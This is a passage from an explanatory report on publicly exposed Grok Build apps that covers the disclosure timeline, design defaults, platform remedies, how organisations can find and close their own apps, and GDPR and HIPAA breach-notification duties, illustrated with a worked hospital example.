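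The company could clear up much of this by disclosing how many apps its staff had published. If the 24 open apps were among 30, the "Only you" default stopped few staff from opening their apps to strangers. If they were among 1,000, 97.6% of staff apps were closed to strangers, compared with 5.3% of the live apps that Claroc found. Staff build more for work than customers do, so the default would not explain the whole gap, but a gap that large would be hard to explain without it.

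### Flaw, leak or user error

People argued on X about whether to blame Grok's settings or the creators who opened access to their apps, henry reported. Journalists often implied an answer through their choice of words.

An article on the French site Developpez.com, *L'agent de codage Grok Build divulgue une multitude d'informations confidentielles* (2026), attributed the exposure to "passive enumeration", not an intrusion. The term means that the researchers compiled the addresses from existing records.

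Dent blamed a flaw in Grok Build. Programmers often use "flaw" to mean that software does something its makers did not intend, and Claroc found no such flaw in the access settings. When the researchers chose "Only you", strangers could reach neither the page nor the data behind it, according to henry. When they chose "Anyone with the link", the server let in anyone who had it, as intended. The login in Claroc's test customer list did have such a flaw, but it was in the code Grok wrote for that one app and does not explain why 35,578 apps opened without sign-in.

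Software can work as intended and still be badly designed. The Common Weakness Enumeration has an entry, CWE-1188, for products that start with an insecure default. Meta's Muse is a close precedent, since its shared pages also opened as Meta had built them to. In a post that Popular AI reproduced, David Singleton announced that "we" had disabled sharing and called the problem a "design flaw". The comparison is not exact, because people creating apps with Grok had a choice of settings that Muse's users lacked, but both products relied on hostnames staying secret.

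European data protection law also treats defaults as part of a product's design. Under Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must not by default become accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". SpaceXSI could argue that clicking Publish is an intervention, but European regulators interpret "the individual" in their guidelines as the person the data describes, and the patient in intensive care did not click Publish. The duty falls on whoever decides why and how to use the data. For a hospital's app that would usually be the hospital, so Article 25 might not make SpaceXSI liable even if the app violated it.

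Januschewsky noted that the Irish data protection authority was already conducting a large inquiry into X over Grok. It opened that inquiry in February, five months before Grok Build appeared, so these apps can't have prompted it.

"Leak" describes the result, and it fits the apps whose creators did not mean strangers to read them. Dent wrote of data leaking from "thousands of users". Claroc estimated that fewer than 1,000 apps held private data, so Dent's figure is plausible only if it includes everyone whose app held internal or sensitive material. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount*, sounds as if the agent sent files out by itself, as the terminal tool had done in July. The article blamed default options, which is closer to the facts.

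User error also contributed. Someone who puts a patient's test results into an app should check who can open it, whatever the form suggests. But when many people make the same mistake on the same form, the form is probably part of the cause. Designers of medical devices prefer "use error" to "user error" for this reason. If two buttons look identical and a nurse presses the wrong one, replacing the nurse won't prevent the next accident. The fairest summary is probably that a poor design led some creators to expose data by mistake.

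### Two days' notice

Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the maker privately and set a date for publishing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. Claroc published two days after its first message on 8 November, with Monday the only full working day in between. It had given Meta ten days in October.

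The long deadlines are meant for flaws in installed software, such as a browser, rather than exposures like this one. The browser's maker has to find the faulty code, fix it and test the fix, and then millions of people have to install it. If the details come out before then, attackers can use them while users can do little to protect themselves.

Grok Build's users didn't need to install a fix, because SpaceXSI could change the preselected setting or close an app on its own servers, much as it had stopped the terminal tool's uploads in July. Creators could also act without waiting for the company, since unpublishing takes an app offline within seconds, according to henry. Early news of the exposure was therefore useful to creators who heard it.

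Project Zero shortens its deadline to seven days when attackers are already exploiting a fault, and CERT/CC may publish earlier or later than 45 days depending on the circumstances. Claroc had no evidence that criminals were reading Grok apps. But the data was already open to them, and since 18 October anyone who had read the first GhostShares report could have tried the same search on grok.me.

Publishing so soon also alerted criminals who had not thought to search for exposed apps. According to Januschewsky, the hospital's and the fire department's apps were among those still online after SpaceXSI had removed its own. Claroc withheld the organisations' names, but anyone who repeated its search could find the apps without them.

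A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that *r* unwelcome visitors a day find the sensitive apps while few people know about the problem, and that publicity multiplies this number by *k*. If the company would use a quiet period to close the apps after *D* days, waiting costs *rD* visits. If publicity gets the apps closed after *t* days, publishing at once costs *krt* visits. Publishing at once is therefore less harmful if

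*t* < *D* / *k*.

If publicity brings ten times as many unwelcome visitors, publishing at once is better than waiting 90 days if the apps close within nine days, but better than waiting a week only if they close within about 17 hours. Three days after publication, Januschewsky said other users' apps were still online.

The comparison assumes that SpaceXSI would have acted on the warning during the week. If it hadn't, the delay would have achieved nothing on the company's side. Claroc had heard nothing and could reasonably doubt that the company would act, although silence over a Sunday and a Monday isn't strong evidence.

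Notice before publication could still have helped the 30 organisations that Claroc had identified. Claroc began writing to them on the day it published, so the hospital group had no time to close its staff list before the method was in the news. If Claroc had written to all 30 on 8 November and published a week later, each would have had a few working days to act. Most of them have more than 1,000 employees and probably a security department, so they would have been more likely than a small firm to find the right person in that time.

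The staff apps started to go offline after a journalist's email, which suggests that a press inquiry could have put pressure on SpaceXSI before anyone described the method publicly. Claroc may have thought that only publicity would make the company act. It was right not to wait for months, but it should have warned the organisations first.

### Protecting everyone else's apps

Removing the staff apps protected SpaceXSI's and X's secrets, and it is the only remedy the company is known to have taken in the first days. As of 12 November, SpaceXSI had not announced what it would do about other users' open apps, according to 凤凰网, and Radar Digital reported no confirmation of a general change to the publishing settings. According to henry, Ars Technica had no clear answer on whether the company would notify other affected customers. Januschewsky, citing the German outlet The Decoder, wrote that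 the company had not promised to contact the creators.

A platform in this position has four main options, which it can combine.

| Measure | What it would achieve | Main cost | SpaceXSI, 10 to 13 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend all sharing | Closes every open app and prevents new exposures | Also takes down about 32,000 apps with nothing sensitive in them | Other users' apps stayed online |
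| Preselect "Only you" | Prevents many accidental exposures in new apps | Some creators send friends a link that doesn't open | No confirmed change |
| Switch existing apps to "Only you" | Keeps strangers out until the creator reopens the app | Games and landing pages stop working until their makers act | No general restriction reported |
| Notify creators | Lets each creator decide with better information | Many people ignore such messages | No reported commitment |

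Suspending all sharing is the fastest option, and Meta did it for Muse. To do the same, SpaceXSI would have to close about 50 open apps for each one that held private data. A small business that uses a Grok app as its landing page could lose customers over a problem that never affected it. The company could instead stop only new publications for a few days while it changed the form. That would annoy fewer people, but the hospital's list would stay online.

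Changing the preselected setting should be easy if staff accounts already start at "Only you". SpaceXSI could also preselect nothing and make every creator choose an audience before publishing, which would add one tap for the maker of a driving game. Neither change would affect the apps already online.

To protect existing apps, SpaceXSI has to restrict them or get their creators to do it. It could start with the apps that few people visit. An app that five people opened last month is more likely to be a staff rota than a successful landing page, and closing it for a few days does little harm even if that guess is wrong. SpaceXSI could probably select these apps from its visitor records without reading their contents. This method would miss a busy app, such as a staff list that hundreds of hospital employees use every day.

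Searching the contents for names, health data and passwords would catch some of those. Claroc's screening shows that an AI model can do much of this work, at least for what appears on an app's first page. But SpaceXSI would be inspecting its customers' data on a large scale, and some of them would resent that after the terminal tool's uploads in July. The model would also make mistakes, closing some harmless games and leaving some private records open.

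Notifying creators takes the least effort and keeps every game online. Only SpaceXSI can notify all of them, because it knows which account published each app. The message would have to explain that strangers can look up an app's address. A reminder of the access setting would not be enough, since the café manager may remember choosing "Anyone with the link" without knowing this.

People who have stopped using Grok won't read even a clear message, and their old apps may still hold data. SpaceXSI could give creators a week to confirm who should be able to open each app, and switch the app to "Only you" if they don't respond. Sensitive apps might stay open during that week, so it would make sense to close those with few visitors immediately and let their creators reopen them. A forgotten game would eventually become private too, but its creator could restore access by changing the setting.

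## Finding and closing an organisation's own open apps

SpaceXSI took down only the apps of its own companies' staff, and Claroc wrote only to organisations it could identify. Other employers have to find their staff's apps themselves.

According to Cornelißen, Claroc advises organisations to find out which app builders their staff use, search passive DNS for those builders' domains and open the results in a private browser window. But a search for grok.me returns tens of thousands of names, and about half are four random words, so looking through them for "hospital" will find only the apps whose makers typed a descriptive name.

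The office's DNS or proxy logs are a better place to start. People mostly open work apps at work, so the logs will probably contain the hostnames. There may be only a dozen names under grok.me, which one person can check in an afternoon. This method misses apps that staff open only at home or over a mobile network.

To find some of those, the IT department can repeat Claroc's survey on a smaller scale. It takes the list of addresses from a DNS archive, loads each first page with an automated browser and searches the text for the organisation's name, its email domain and the names of its internal systems. Checking the 43,551 addresses that Claroc tried would take about 12 hours at one page a second. A program that only downloads the raw page could miss the data, as it would have on Muse's shared pages. The search will open strangers' private records, so the program should save only pages that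 match, and nobody should sign in to someone else's app. The department would be wise to ask a lawyer before starting.

Asking staff can reveal apps that neither search would find. "Have you put anything you made with AI at a web address?" is a better question than "Do you use Grok Build?", because people may not know the tool's name or may have used another one. They will answer more honestly if they don't expect punishment. A US hospital can't promise complete immunity, because HHS's *Breach Notification*, the health department's guide to the federal rule, requires "appropriate sanctions" for staff who ignore breach procedures. But the hospital can tell staff that reporting their own apps is part of following those procedures.

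For each app, the organisation should record the address, the builder, the account that published it, the access setting, the kind of data it holds and a person responsible for it. The organisation should start closing apps before this inventory is finished. If an app contains patients' names, the organisation should close it within minutes of finding it.

### Restrict first, then investigate

The owner should photograph the current access setting, which takes a few seconds, and then switch the app to "Only you". If colleagues need the app that day, the owner can choose "Invited users" instead. For patient data, "Only you" is usually the better choice because the organisation may have no right to keep such data with that builder.

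Restricting access to an open app is better than deleting it in a panic, which is the usual mistake. Both keep strangers out equally well, but deletion may also destroy the database, the list of accounts that signed in and the only record of what was exposed, all of which the organisation will need to work out whom to warn. The owner can still open a restricted app and save a copy of its data and code.

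If the app belongs to an employee's personal account, the IT department can't change the setting itself, so it has to phone her, even if she is on holiday. If she has left her job and won't answer, the department can send the builder proof that the data belongs to the organisation and ask it to close the app. The department shouldn't try to get into her account.

The next step is to replace any passwords or keys in the app's code. Whoever runs the system that a key opens should cancel the key, issue a new one, and check the system's records for use of the old one. Cancelling a key immediately may break other programs that rely on it. That disruption is acceptable for a key to patient records, but a key that fetches weather forecasts can stay active until its replacement is working. If the owner exported the code to GitHub, the same passwords may be there too.

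The organisation should also ask the builder to preserve its records of visits to the app, giving the exact hostname and dates. Companies often delete such records on a schedule, so a request sent a month later may be useless. The office's own logs show only visits from the office, so they can't replace the builder's records.

Someone should then open the address in a private window without signing in. Popular AI advises checking the data as well as the page. Any address the app also has on the organisation's own domain needs the same check. An app that will stay in use with its own login should also pass the outside-account test.

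### What remains after an app is closed

The hostname stays in the DNS archives. DomainTools, which sells such records, says its sensors have been collecting them for more than a decade. If the owner later reopens the app at the same address, strangers will be able to find it again through the old entry. A new address gives only brief protection, so the owner still has to restrict access in the app's settings.

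Copies of an app's contents may survive in search engines' caches, on public scanning sites and on the computers of earlier visitors. The organisation can ask the search engines and scanning sites to remove their copies, but it can do little about a visitor who saved the page. It should write to several search engines. Januschewsky recalls that the more than 370,000 shared Grok conversations that Forbes reported in August 2025 could be found through Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

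Grok's Remix feature could leave another kind of copy. If someone remixed the app while it was open, the remix has its own address and access setting. It is unclear whether a remix includes the original's database, but names or passwords written into the code would presumably be copied too. The owner should search for remixes and ask SpaceXSI about any she can't see.

### The European duty to report

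The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) covers all personal data, including a hospital's employee list as well as its patients' charts. Under Article 33, the organisation responsible for the data, called the "controller", must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. It may skip the report only if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If it reports after 72 hours, it must explain the delay.

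It is less clear whether an open app counts as a breach before anyone has found it. *Personal data breaches*, a page by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), defines a breach as a security incident that leads to harm such as unauthorised disclosure of personal data or access to it. An employer with complete records of visits to the app, all by its own staff, could argue that neither had happened. Without those records it can't show this, and it would be safer to treat the app as a breach.

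The 72 hours begin when the controller becomes aware of the breach. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), that is when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data, which may be after a warning arrives. For an open app this makes little difference, since anyone can confirm the warning by opening the address.

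The report must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken, give a contact and, where possible, state the approximate number of people and records affected. A controller that doesn't yet know all this can send the rest later. *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, a commentary by the law firm Wyrick, concludes from the board's worked examples that a controller shouldn't wait to report until it has fully assessed the risk. Even if the controller decides not to report, it must keep a record of the breach and of what it did.

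Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people concerned without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

The reporting deadline for an app found in November 2026 was still 72 hours, but it may become 96. The European Commission has proposed the longer deadline and would require reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches, according to Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position that also contains 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). But negotiations couldn't start until the European Parliament had settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

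### The American duty to tell patients

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers less data and allows more time. It applies to health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the companies that handle patient information for them. It doesn't cover a hospital's personnel records, so the list of 3,500 employees that Claroc found would fall outside it, though state laws might apply.

If a hospital discloses patient information in a way the privacy rules don't permit, the law presumes a breach. The hospital can rebut this by showing a low probability that the information was compromised. According to HHS, the hospital must consider at least four things: how easily the information identifies people, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. The hospital bears the burden of proof, so it has a strong reason to secure the visitor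 records on the first day.

If the presumption stands, the hospital must write to the patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*, which reproduces the health department's commentary, explains that a hospital may take a reasonable time to investigate but should then write as soon as it reasonably can.

A hospital can discover a breach, in the legal sense, before its managers know of it. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, the reporting period starts when any workforce member other than the person who committed the breach knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence.

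### When an employee built the app

An employer usually has these duties even if nobody approved the app. A nurse who uses patients' data to do her job is acting for the hospital, which remains the controller in Europe and the "covered entity" in the United States. If she took the data for a purpose of her own, she might be a controller herself, but the hospital would still have lost control of the data and would have a breach to assess.

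The builder's terms matter mostly because they affect what the organisation can demand from the builder. A business account may come with a contract under which the builder processes data on the customer's behalf. In Europe, a builder working under such a contract must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. In the United States, a company that handles patient information for a hospital has at most 60 days to tell the hospital. An employee with a personal account has usually accepted only the consumer terms, which on services of this kind commonly make users responsible for whatever they upload. Her employer may have no contract with the builder.

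This can make the app a problem even with the right access setting. A US hospital generally needs a business associate contract before another company may store patient information for it. Without one, putting the names into the app may itself have been an impermissible disclosure, and changing the setting to "Only you" doesn't fix that. European law similarly requires a contract with a processor. The organisation should therefore read the terms that applied to the account it used, not those of a business plan it might have bought.

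### A nurse's app with 40 patients

Suppose a nurse builds an app on Monday 2 November 2026 to hand over tasks between shifts. It holds the names, bed numbers and care tasks of 40 patients, and she publishes it with "Anyone with the link" selected. Three weeks later, a stranger emails the hospital to say he can read it. The hospital's deadlines depend on where it is, but the work it needs to do on the first day is the same everywhere.

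| When | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Monday 23 November, 9:00 | The privacy officer reads the email and writes down the time. |
| 9:15 | A technician opens the app without signing in and takes a screenshot. |
| 9:25 | The nurse photographs the access setting, switches to "Only you" and prints the day's tasks for the ward. |
| 9:35 | The technician reloads the address in a new private window and gets a demand to sign in. |
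| By 14:00 | The nurse saves the data and code. The technician finds the ward's shared password in the code and has it changed. The hospital asks SpaceXSI for all visits since 2 November. |
| Tuesday 24 November | The privacy officer assesses the risk and finds no proof that strangers stayed away. |
| Thursday 26 November, 9:00 | **EU:** the 72 hours end, counted cautiously from the email. |
| Friday 22 January 2027 | **US:** last day to write to the patients. |
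| Monday 1 March 2027 | **US:** last day to report the breach to the health department. |

On Tuesday the European hospital can easily decide that it must report to the authority. At least one stranger has read patients' names next to their care tasks, so it can't call a risk unlikely. It sends a first report on Wednesday, giving the number of patients and promising the visitor records later. It must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high. Care tasks can reveal a diagnosis, and nobody knows who else has copied them, so the hospital should tell all 40 patients that week. The proposed 96-hour limit would have given it until Friday morning to report, and it would probably still have had to report under the higher threshold.

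The American hospital has more time to learn who visited. Suppose SpaceXSI replies on 4 December that one person opened the app, apart from the ward's staff and the hospital's technician. If that person is the man who sent the email, and he confirms in writing that he kept nothing, the hospital might be able to show a low probability of compromise, though it would have to record its reasoning. If the records include four visitors the hospital can't identify, or SpaceXSI never replies, the hospital can't show this. It should then write to the patients in December, because waiting until 22 January with nothing left to investigate would be hard to defend.

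The letters go by first-class post, or by email to patients who have agreed to that. If the hospital lacks a current address for ten or more of the 40 patients, it also has to post a notice on its home page for at least 90 days or in major local media. The health department accepts reports of breaches affecting fewer than 500 people once a year, up to 60 days after the year ends, so the deadline is in March. The hospital would also have to inform the press if the breach affected more than 500 residents of a state.

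If another nurse had noticed on 9 November that the app opened on his wife's phone, the hospital would count as having discovered the breach that day, even if he had told nobody. The January deadline for the letters would then move up to 8 January. Staff therefore need to know whom to call, even about an app they didn't build.

### Rules for the next app

A ban on all app builders is hard to enforce, because the nurse had a real problem to solve and could use a phone to solve it. If the hospital blocked grok.me on its network, she might just switch to a mobile connection, where the hospital's logs wouldn't show her app. An approved builder gives her a legitimate way to do the same job, but the hospital has to pay for business accounts, check the contract and choose a product that lets administrators restrict public publishing, as OpenAI's does. Some staff will like the approved tool less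 than the one they use at home.

The app should contain only made-up data until someone has tested who can get in. Grok can invent 40 patients in a minute, and the access test takes about 15 minutes. The delay will annoy people who need the app for the next shift, and made-up records may not reveal every fault, such as a name too long for its box. But if the test shows that unauthorised people can get in, the hospital can fix the bug without having to notify anyone, because the app held no real patient data.

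Each app also needs a named owner with a work account, so that the hospital can still close it when the owner leaves. Someone else then has to take over an app they didn't build and may not understand. If nobody is willing to, the hospital should save what it must keep and close the app.

An expiry date closes the apps that people forget. If staff publish five apps a month and never close any, the hospital will have 120 to watch after two years. If each app closes after 90 days unless its owner renews it, there will be about 15, plus the renewed ones. Sooner or later an app will close while a ward still needs it, so the owner should get a warning a week ahead, and closing an app should switch it to "Only you" rather than delete it. A shorter period makes sense for apps that hold patient data. With a 14-day limit, the nurse's app would have closed on 16 November, a week before the email arrived.
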